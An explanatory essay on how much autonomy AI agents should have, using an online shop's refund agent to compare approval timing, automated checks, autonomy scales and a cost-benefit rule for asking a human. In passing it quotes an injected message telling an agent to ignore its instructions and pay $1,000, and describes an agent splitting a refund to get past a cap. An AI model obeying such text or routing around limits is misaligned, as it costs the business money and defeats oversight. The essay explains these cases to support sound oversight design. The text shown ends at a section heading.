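# How much autonomy AI systems should have and when humans should intervene

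## What is being decided when an AI agent is given autonomy?

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running a command, sending an email, changing a record or paying out money. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and prepare reports, and each company must decide how much an agent may do before a person steps in.

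### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it tools, which are functions that a program can run when the model outputs a tool request, and runs the model in a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The model receives a task and a list of available tools, then responds with text, a tool request, or both. The surrounding program runs the requested tool and returns the result to the model, which responds again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports that all the tests pass. Larger jobs can involve dozens of tool calls.

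In this arrangement, the model only outputs requests, and an ordinary program either carries them out or doesn't. Approvals, limits and automatic checks mostly apply after the model outputs a request and before the program acts on it.

OpenAI's 2025 *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents from simple chatbots by whether the language model controls the workflow. This difference changes the consequences of a mistake. A chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that a shop owes her a refund. That may cause trouble if she relies on it, but a person still has to make the payment and may notice the error. An agent that makes the same mistake sends the money itself, before anyone reads about it, and then uses the result in its next step. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that simple errors can compound in this way over many steps.

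Sometimes no single step looks wrong at all. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the case of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step alone is innocuous, and together they may amount to a data leak. (Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan give as an affiliation Kyvvu, a company developing a product that checks agents' actions.)

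### A shop's agent, and three things to keep apart

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers by email. It has three tools, which look up orders, send replies and pay refunds. A customer writes that her $80 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, finds the purchase and the delivery date, requests an $80 refund, and emails her the result once it comes back.

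Capability is what the agent can do, such as reading the complaint correctly, comparing it with the shop's returns policy and arriving at the right amount. Permission is what the agent is technically allowed to do, whether or not it asks first, including whether it has access to the refund tool and how much the tool will pay. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person's involvement. The shop can set autonomy without changing the agent's capability or permissions, by letting it pay the $80 alone or making it wait for an employee.

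*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background without supervision. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user.

People who configure agents easily confuse permission with autonomy, and the names of the settings add to the confusion. In Anthropic's kit, the "allowed tools" setting lists the tools an agent can use without asking for approval. Despite the name, tools missing from the list stay available. Anthropic warns that if a developer lists only the file-reading tool and also turns on the mode that skips approval prompts, the agent can still run shell commands and write files. To block those actions, the developer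 has to use a separate list of disallowed tools.

An instruction to the model also differs from a permission. The shop can tell its agent never to refund more than $200, and the agent will probably comply, but Kaptein and colleagues observe that a prompt only makes the bad action less likely. If the model requests the action anyway, nothing prevents it. Technical rules can also cover less than they appear to. Anthropic notes that a rule against writing to a certain folder stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still open files there itself. A developer who wants the folder closed needs the operating system to enforce the limit.

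### Which actions, at what moment, after what check

Once the model and the job are settled, the shop must decide three things: which actions the agent may take on its own; when a person can approve, change, stop or undo what the agent does; and what check an action must pass before it takes effect.

On the first, OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up the lamp order is low risk. The guide says that cancelling orders, making payments and authorising "large refunds" call for human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. A refund of $80 and one of $8,000 use the same tool, so a single rating per tool is too coarse to separate large refunds from small ones. The shop has to sort individual actions,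 taking their amounts into account.

The second choice concerns timing. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, describes how this works. When the agent requests a tool that needs approval, the program records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the request, the same run resumes from that state, even if the answer comes much later. At the shop, an employee sees a proposed $80 refund for a broken lamp and clicks yes or no while the customer waits.

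Pausing an agent for approval does not guarantee that a person will review its request. OpenAI says the decision can come from "a person or policy", and the sample code on its page approves every pending request automatically. The code is only an example, but a company that copied it unchanged would have an approval step without human review.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. The employee now sees refunds on a screen and has a button that halts the agent. This gives very little protection for the lamp refund, because the payment may go through before the employee has read the line, leaving only the next refund to stop. The arrangement works better when actions take a while, or when the shop adds a delay, for instance by holding each refund for an hour before sending it to the bank.

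Later still, a person can review actions the agent has already taken. The agent pays the $80 and writes to the customer, and that evening someone goes through the day's refunds. The reviewer can try to recover a wrong payment and can change the rules for tomorrow, but cannot stop the original payment. Kaptein and colleagues treat the choice between checking before and after an action as the most consequential decision in building such a system, because a check before the action can prevent a violation, while a later one can only detect and record it. They also grant that the later check is sometimes the only one available, as when a company rents an agent from an outside service that provides logs but no way to intercept actions. The usefulness of the later check then depends on what the company can undo, since a shop may recover a mistaken refund but cannot unsend an email.

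The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by the European Commission list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to oversight. In the lamp example, the timing of oversight seems to matter at least as much as the amount, since an employee who watches the screen all day may prevent less than one who answers a few well-chosen requests. Reading these terms only as a scale from more supervision to less would therefore probably miss part of what distinguishes good oversight.

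### What a check can return

An automated check can take the human approver's place between the request and the action. Rule-based checks apply fixed, written conditions, such as a maximum amount, while model-based checks use a second AI model to judge the action. Either kind can stop an action only if it is synchronous, meaning that the action has to wait for the check. Agents built with Anthropic's kit wait by default. Developers can also let a check run in the background, but Anthropic points out that it then cannot block anything, because the agent has already moved on. OpenAI offers the same choice and recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

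Where a check is placed matters as well as when it runs. In OpenAI's kit, a check on incoming messages runs only for the first agent in a chain, and OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. In the shop's case, a filter that screens the customer's email for abuse does not check the size of the refund.

A synchronous check on the lamp refund can end in four ways:

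| Result | The refund | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The shop pays $80 | Reads that the payment went through and writes to the customer |
| Block | No money moves | Stops work on the request |
| Send back with a reason | No money moves | Reads the reason, then tries something else or tells the customer it cannot help |
| Escalate | The request waits | Pauses until an employee decides |

The middle two are easy to confuse, and different products use the same words for them. When a rule in Anthropic's kit denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the result of the call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. When Kaptein and colleagues speak of a block, the whole task ends in failure and the incident goes to a person. Denying only the call preserves more useful work. If the agent has requested $800 for an $80 lamp, a message that the amount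 exceeds the order value lets it correct the mistake in one turn. But it also gives the agent another attempt, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. An agent refused a $250 refund might request two refunds of $125, which would get past a limit per payment but not a limit per order.

Anthropic's checks can also rewrite a request before allowing it. In the shop, for example, a check could reduce a refund to the price of the order. When checks disagree, a denial overrides a request to ask a person, which overrides an approval. A person's refusal may or may not stop the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, if a user refuses with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial and continues working. If the user refuses the main agent's request without a comment, the turn ends.

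Escalation also needs a rule for what happens if the employee doesn't respond. For sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means the action does not happen if the review times out.

### How the choices affect one another

A narrower permission can replace an approval. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, someone building a refund agent proposes limits meant to make merchants comfortable with dropping manual approvals. The agent could never pay more than the order value or $200, a run of errors would pause it and bring in a human, and every action would be recorded. The post reports no results, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Employees who approve refunds are there partly to catch absurdly large ones, and a cap in the payment tool blocks those without human review.

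The cap doesn't replace the other part of the employee's job, which is to judge whether the lamp was really broken. It limits the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. A shop that drops approvals because it has a cap would therefore also want a limit on total refunds per day, or an evening review.

Anthropic's kit has a mode that automatically denies any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Combined with a short list of tools that run freely, this mode produces an agent that never waits for anyone but can do only a narrow set of things. That suits a job that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

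One of these choices can also accidentally undo another. Anthropic's software passes each request through a fixed sequence of steps, and the function that lets a developer ask a person for approval comes last. If a rule at an earlier step approves the refund tool, any conditions the developer wrote into that last function are, in Anthropic's words, "silently bypassed". The agent would then pay refunds without asking the employee, even though the shop had set up an approval procedure.

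### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent with too little autonomy is of little use. If an employee must approve every lookup, reply and refund, the customer waits for her $80 and the staff do much of the work the agent was meant to take over. Kaptein and colleagues formalize the extreme case, a system that blocks every task and so has no violations but produces no value. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, accepts in its governance framework for agentic AI that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". People who approve request after request also pay less attention to each, a decline known as approval fatigue. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for cases where the material is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone.

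When an agent has too much autonomy, its errors take effect without anyone noticing. OpenAI's guide illustrates its checks with a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. If no cap, check or approval step stops a shop's agent from acting on such a message, the shop may not notice until it finds money missing from its accounts.

A shop can have both failures at once. If the same employee has to approve every order lookup, the one refund that needed careful review can be the fortieth prompt of the morning, and the employee approves it on record without reading it.

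## What do levels of autonomy settle, and what do they leave open?

An AI agent might look up orders freely but wait for an employee before paying a refund. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to describe such arrangements by ranking systems on numbered scales, which run from a person doing all the work to a machine doing all of it. Regulators and companies have adopted these scales, but they don't all measure the same thing, and in 2012 an advisory board told the US Department of Defense to stop using them.

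### From undersea robots to four kinds of work

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Small computers could by then take over parts of this work, but no robot could do an unfamiliar job on the seabed alone, so the practical problem was how to divide the work. Their scale has ten levels:

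| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job and leaves only the execution to the computer |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves |
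| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all, and reports only if it judges that the person should know |

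Level 5 puts a human in the loop, and level 6 is one way of putting a human on the loop. If an employee has to approve the $80 refund for the broken lamp before the shop pays it, the refund is at level 5. If the shop instead holds each payment for an hour so that the employee can cancel it, the refund is at level 6. From level 7 on, the person no longer influences the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told about it afterwards.

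A single level describes a system poorly when the system does several kinds of work. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The shop's agent can be near the top for gathering, because it pulls up the order by itself, and for analysis, because it compares the complaint with the returns policy. It is in the middle for deciding and paying, because it proposes an amount and waits. Four levels describe the agent better than one, but they still don't distinguish an $80 refund from an $8,000 refund, because paying either one is the same function.

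### Operating conditions and takeover in cars

The best-known levels today are probably those for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of the J3016 standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). A system's level depends on how much of the driving it does, under what conditions, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

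"Driving" here means operating a vehicle in traffic in real time and excludes decisions such as where to go. At Level 1 the system helps with steering or speed. At Level 2 it helps with both, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take control at any time. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on, but at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain. ANSI's explainer *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021* defines this domain as the conditions the makers designed the system for, which may be limited by geography, traffic, speed or type of road. Level 5 has no such limits.

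Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must be ready to take over. In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) noted that a system able to do all the driving may still be unable to cope with every failure. A Level 3 system can therefore request that the person in the driver's seat take over, while a Level 4 system handles the failure itself.

Someone who worked on the standard told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the scale has no in-between steps such as "Level 2-Plus". But the boundaries seem a little softer than that, because the 2021 edition recognises that a Level 3 system may do some of the fallback itself and that a Level 4 system may send some alerts to the people in the car, according to SAE Update (2021).

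Two rules in the standard carry over well to agents. First, the level belongs to the feature in use, so a single car can pass through several levels in one drive. Second, a person's role depends on the design, not on what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, and an employee who clicks yes without reading is still formally the approver.

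### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, names each of its five levels after the user's role. Its running example is an agent whose user wants a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and working environment are the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

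At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work, opens the browser and picks the sources. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request or completes lines of code, and does only what the user has asked for or approved. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks. For example, the agent might read the literature while the user analyses the data. The user can rewrite the agent's work or take over any part of it at any time.

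At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The agent asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly or take control. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs consent for a consequential action. It picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas a level 3 agent would ask what the report should look like.

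At level 5, the user is only an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* finds few good uses for such agents outside closed test environments, and some researchers argue that nobody should build them. Among the systems of mid-2025, the essay places OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2, the coding agent Devin at level 4, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at level 5.

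The role names can mislead anyone who knows another scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), whose labels describe the AI. On the older scale, a consultant is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the word for a user who advises while the agent is in charge of the work. A buyer who heard only that a product was "at consultant level" could be wrong about whether the user or the agent is in charge.

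Morris and colleagues also expect higher autonomy to come with more capable AI. Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead treat autonomy as a design decision, and they show why this difference matters for safety testing. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely by itself, while another needs a user to click to approve. A test of whether each agent succeeds alone would rate the second as safer, even though the only difference between them is a single click.

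Autonomy is easier to separate from capability in capable agents than in weak ones. Under the essay's approach, weak agents could run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To obtain one, the developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

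A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so a shop that let its refund agent start cancelling orders would have to apply again. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents and avoid, for instance, building a system entirely of level 1 agents, all waiting for instructions.

The weakest part of this proposal is probably its test, which the essay calls an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level.

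That procedure fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that pays refunds without asking anyone and gets a third of them wrong would miss a 90% success threshold on its own. The test would therefore put it below level 5, even though nobody at the shop steps in. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but a certificate would have to state how much the agent will do without help.

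### Reading autonomy from the code

A cheaper method is to read an agent's program without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. (Gagan Bansal co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced AutoGen.) Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the available actions and the environment in which the agent runs. The other three concern oversight: how agents pass work among themselves, when they consult a person, and what anyone can see of their activity.

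An AutoGen developer can set an agent to ask for human input always, never, or only about when to stop. Seven of the ten applications were rated "higher" for acting without consulting a user, and eight were rated "higher" for their actions because they could run arbitrary code. A single score would hide the combination found in one of these eight, GPT-Academic, which always consulted the user but scored "higher" on actions, environment and interaction among agents.

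The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 on whether a person stays in the loop but only 0.30 on the available actions, partly because developers add custom tools, which complicate the review. The sample is small, but it suggests that outsiders reading an agent's code can judge more reliably whether it asks for permission than what it could do.

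Even an agent's setting for human input can be a misleading guide to its autonomy. An agent set to "always" ask may carry on after a delay if its developer configured an automatic reply, and an agent that talks to a person may be running many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that this may depend on which actions require approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider code inspection a useful preliminary step, but object that it misses how user and agent interact in practice.

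Most of the applications kept the framework's default settings for oversight, a finding that is useful even to readers who doubt the scores. One exception, Composio, consistently switched off the protected environment in which AutoGen runs code by default. Whoever writes the defaults therefore has a large influence on how much autonomy agents have.

### Grading the refund agent

One version of the shop's agent works under the first three rows below. The fourth row shows another way to handle refunds.

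| What the agent does | On the ten-level scale (1978) | On the user-role scale (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order and leaves an entry in a log | 8 | 5, observer |
| Emails the customer and copies in an employee | 7 | 5, observer |
| Pays a refund once an employee approves it | 5 | 4, approver |
| Pays a refund after an hour unless an employee cancels it | 6 | No exact match |

If the shop had to choose one number on the user-role scale, it would probably choose 4, since the agent needs an employee's approval for some things. A shop whose agent asks only about refunds above $5,000 would also choose 4. On the ten-level scale, the first shop could average 8, 7 and 5 to get about 7. But at level 7 the agent issues a refund before any employee knows about it, which is what the shop wanted to prevent.

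The last row fits neither of the top two roles. An approver must consent before the agent acts, and an observer can only shut down the whole agent, but this employee can cancel a single payment. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is arguably the customer. She can neither approve nor stop the payment, and the employee, who can cancel it, has no place on the scale unless the shop treats the employee as the user.

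### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) makes a broader version of the same complaint. The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many Defense Department-funded studies of autonomy levels and called them counter-productive. An unmanned aircraft performs many functions at once, some controlled by a person and some delegated to the computer, so it can be at several levels at the same time. This division of control also changes during a mission.

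The task force was most concerned about the use of levels as a development plan. In its account, engineers built the functions that the next level required instead of asking which combination of person and machine would do the job best, and this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed. The task force was not wary of autonomy in general, and it concluded that the military was making too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing. It recommended a framework that states who does what in each phase of a mission and shows the trade-offs.

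*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the Board's argument. The two documents are not independent, because the Board's report cites earlier work by David Woods, one of the article's four authors. The article adds a distinction that the Board's summary lacks, between autonomy as self-sufficiency (the ability to cope alone) and autonomy as self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A single scale cannot show whether a machine's freedom matches its abilities. NASA's engineers managed the early Mars rovers closely because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, and left some of the rovers' abilities unused, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. Over-trust is the reverse, when people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

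They also deny that levels always form an order. The ten-level scale is an example, because a computer that reports whatever it thinks important (level 9) is not obviously more autonomous than one that reports only when asked (level 8). And they object that levels encourage designers to think a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. For example, an employee who used to investigate complaints and now approves payments has a different job, and may do it less well.

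These objections apply to some scales more than others. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that levels are not human-centred, but the user-role scale is defined entirely by the human's role. J3016 grades the feature in use rather than the vehicle, which partly avoids the problem of a system being at several levels at once. The Board grants that Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, and it objects largely to people treating them as a progression. A critique of the SAE levels in Technology and Society similarly objects that they point in one direction, with no consideration of whether the end point is desirable.

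### Where a short label still helps

People still use levels despite the criticism. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) introduces another five-level scale and maps it onto the 1978 scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Popularity alone doesn't answer the critics, but some jobs need a short label. A certificate needs one that a stranger can read quickly, and researchers comparing degrees of computer control need names for their conditions.

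Liability may be the best example. After a crash, an insurer or a court will want to know whether the person in the seat was driving, standing by to take over or riding as a passenger. They can learn from the SAE level which role the designers intended. ANSI notes that the US Department of Transportation adopted the levels and that the standard can help lawmakers, although it is descriptive and imposes no duties. Cihon and colleagues likewise expect measures of autonomy to help divide responsibility between the developers and users of agents.

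The same clarity can lead to unfair blame. If the shop's documents name an employee as the approver, the shop can blame that person for a bad refund even if the job left no time to read the request. The Defense Science Board lists failures "attributed to 'human error'" among the consequences of design trade-offs that nobody examined openly.

### What the shop still has to write down

If the shop chooses level 4 of the user-role scale, the employee answers yes or no to certain requests and leaves the planning to the agent. The level leaves open which actions the agent must ask about. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this among its open questions and warns that an agent may struggle to recognise which of its actions are consequential.

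The shop could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by writing the triggers itself. It might require approval for any refund above $200, a second refund to the same customer within a month, and any refund where the order lookup failed. Another shop could choose different triggers and still be at level 4.

The levels also leave open how quickly a person must respond. The shop's employee and the user of an agent that asks to disconnect a hacked server are both approvers. But a customer can usually wait until morning for $80, while the request to disconnect the server needs an answer much sooner. The car levels leave a similar gap, since "Level 3" means that a person must be ready to take over but doesn't by itself specify how many seconds they have to do so.

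The shop therefore needs a deadline after which its rule for unanswered requests applies. If that rule lets small refunds go through, those refunds move from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The employee who used to approve them can then only stop them before the deadline.

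## When is it worth stopping an agent to ask a person?

A shop that requires approval for refunds above $200 could just as easily have set the limit at $50 or $1,000. To choose a limit on better grounds, it has to compare the burden of each approval with the losses that approval prevents, which takes six quantities and a little algebra.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the agent is about to issue a refund, and the shop can either let it pay at once or have an employee check first. Let p be the chance that the refund is harmful, for instance because the customer's claim is false. Let L be the shop's loss if a harmful refund goes through, and V its gain from a sound one, such as repeat business. The employee stops a share h of harmful refunds (the catch rate) and a share f of sound ones (the false-block rate). Each review costs c, which covers the employee's time and the delay.

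If the agent pays without asking, the shop gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average it gets:

(1 − p)V − pL

If the employee reviews the refund first, a sound refund goes through with probability 1 − f and a harmful one with probability 1 − h. The shop pays c in every case:

(1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − h)L − c

The difference between these two results is what the shop gains by asking:

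phL − (1 − p)fV − c

The first term is the loss the employee prevents, the second is the value lost to false blocks, and the third is the cost of the review. Asking pays when the total is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives the threshold:

p > (c + fV) / (hL + fV)

If c is larger than hL, the right-hand side is above 1, so asking is not worthwhile even when the refund is certain to be harmful. This is why an agent should usually look up orders without asking. A mistaken lookup costs the shop almost nothing, so a reviewer could prevent almost no loss.

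### A refund with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound $500 refund is worth $20 to the shop (V), a bad one loses the full $500 (L), a review costs $2 (c), and the employee wrongly blocks 2% of sound refunds (f = 0.02). The top of the fraction is then $2.40.

With an employee who catches 80% of bad refunds, the denominator is $400.40 and the threshold is about 0.6%, so the shop should ask whenever it thinks more than one such refund in about 170 is bad. The threshold rises to 3.5% if the catch rate h is 0.136, and to 9.4% if h is 0.05. These two lower rates come from an Anthropic test that the blogger Simon Willison describes. In that test, 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command planted among a coding agent's requests, and the rate was around 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

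Suppose 2% of these refunds are bad. With the attentive employee, the shop gains about $5.60 per review on average. With a catch rate of 0.136, it loses about $1 per review, because reviewing costs more than the bad refunds it stops.

Both h and f depend on what the reviewer sees. In the user study *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants with a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. With information about the consequences, these rates fell to 24.2% and 85.8%. So h rose from 0.45 to 0.76, but f also rose, from 0.08 to 0.14. With the shop's other figures, the threshold falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%, because the extra false blocks offset much of the benefit. A fuller prompt probably also takes longer to read, which raises c.

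### Acting, asking or refusing

The rule compares asking only with letting the agent act. The shop can also refuse, and then it neither gains V nor loses L.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), analyzed this kind of choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

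Horvitz calculated the expected value of each option at every probability that the user wanted an appointment, and had the program take the option with the highest value. A needless question bothers a user less than an unwanted calendar window, but a user who wants the appointment is slightly better off if the program makes it without asking. Asking is therefore best when the probability is in a middle range. The program should do nothing if the probability is lower and act if it is higher. The range depends on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts, while a user in a hurry loses more if the help doesn't come.

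For refunds, p is the chance of harm, so the agent should act when p is low and refuse when it is high. With the invented figures and a catch rate of 0.8, the shop does best if the agent pays when p is below 0.6%, asks when it is between 0.6% and about 15%, and refuses when it is higher. With a catch rate of 0.136, the range for asking shrinks to between 3.5% and 3.9%. With a catch rate of 0.05, asking is never the best choice, because refusing becomes better than paying at 3.8%, while asking doesn't until 9.4%. A shop with such inattentive reviewers would do better to let the agent pay or decline each refund without asking, at least if a wrongly declined customer costs it no more than the missed $20.

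LookOut also let its users set the two thresholds by hand. Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen this way still implies values for the outcomes. The shop's $200 limit also implies such values, even if nobody at the shop has worked them out.

The idea is older than agents. Chow (1970) studied pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify a case, which researchers call rejection. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only above 80%. The shop's rule is the same as Chow's when the reviewer is perfect (h = 1 and f = 0). The shop's threshold then becomes c / L, or 0.4% for the $500 refund. The 2020 paper also points out that a system only has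 to determine which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. That helps the shop, which may be able to tell that a refund's risk is above 0.6% without knowing by how much.

### The same agent in different settings

Changing only L and c can reverse the answer. The table shows how high p must be before asking is worthwhile, with V fixed at $20, f at 0.02 and h at 0.8.

| Loss from a bad refund | Review costs $0.50 | Review costs $2 | Review costs $20 |
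|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 32% |
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| $8,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Suppose the agent handles refunds of $80, $500 and $8,000, and is wrong about 2% of refunds of every size. If a review costs $2, it should pay the $80 refund without asking and ask about the other two. If the only available reviewer is a manager who costs $20 a review, it should ask only about the $8,000 refund. If a review costs 50 cents, it should ask about all three.

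Under the rule, a company should review either all or none of a batch of identical actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how this changes when errors spread, so that one unreviewed mistake makes later unreviewed actions more harmful. In its example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of a review. The company should therefore review nothing if errors don't spread, but about a fifth of the actions if they spread as the example assumes. The result depends on the chosen parameters, as the text says, and on the assumption that review removes all the harm.

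Being able to undo an action lowers L, the expected loss from a mistake. Suppose the shop pays the $500 as store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it. If the shop recovers nine bad credits in ten, and correcting a bad credit costs $5 on average, L falls from $500 to $55. At $2 a review, the threshold for asking rises from 0.6% to 5.4%, so an agent whose chance of error is between those figures no longer has to ask. But the recovery rate depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. If nobody checks the credits until the end of the month, customers may already have spent most of the bad ones, which would bring L back close to $500.

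Delay works through c, and it can cost far more than the reviewer's time. Suppose an agent wants to disconnect a server that it believes an intruder has entered. Say that a correct disconnection saves $10,000, a mistaken one costs $5,000 in lost sales, and h and f are 0.8 and 0.02. During the day an engineer answers within a minute, and the question costs $20. The agent should then ask if the chance of a false alarm is above about 5%. At three in the morning, the engineer needs most of an hour to respond, and a real intruder does $2,000 of damage in the meantime. Waiting costs that much only if the alarm is real, so the agent should then disconnect the server by itself unless the chance of a false alarm is above about 35%. (These figures are invented too.)

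A shop can also lower c by choosing when to ask. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users spent on a message before they wanted scheduling help, and made the program wait about that long before offering it. A shop's agent can similarly hold refund questions for a quiet moment if the customer isn't in a hurry.

### When nobody knows p or L

The shop can measure c fairly easily, but the chance of harm is harder to estimate because bad refunds are rare and some are never discovered. Chow assumed that the system knew the relevant probabilities, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes is usually untrue in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposed a separate threshold for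 each class of case. The shop might set one threshold for damage claims and another for parcels that never arrived, since its estimates for the two may be wrong by different amounts.

An error in p costs money when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the shop believes that 0.5% of its $500 refunds are bad, it won't ask. If the true figure is 5% and review has a catch rate of 0.8, the shop loses an average of about $17.60 on each refund it doesn't review. p may also change over time. Once customers learn that the agent pays claims below $200 without review, dishonest ones have a reason to claim $190.

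Some losses have no agreed monetary value. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can estimate a possible fine, but it can't easily put a number on the harm to the customer whose address was shared. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Lonkar (2026) warns that a universal set of weights for errors would create false precision, and leaves each institution to map errors to its own workflows.

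It can help to use the rule to find how large a loss would justify asking. With p at 1%, h at 0.8 and the other figures as before, asking is worthwhile if the loss is above about $300. People who can't agree on a dollar value for a privacy breach may still agree that it is worse than losing $300. A rule can also limit the chance of serious harm separately from the average loss. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent may proceed only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a limit. Somebody still has to choose these limits, so the disagreement mostly shifts to what they should be.

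### More questions, less attention

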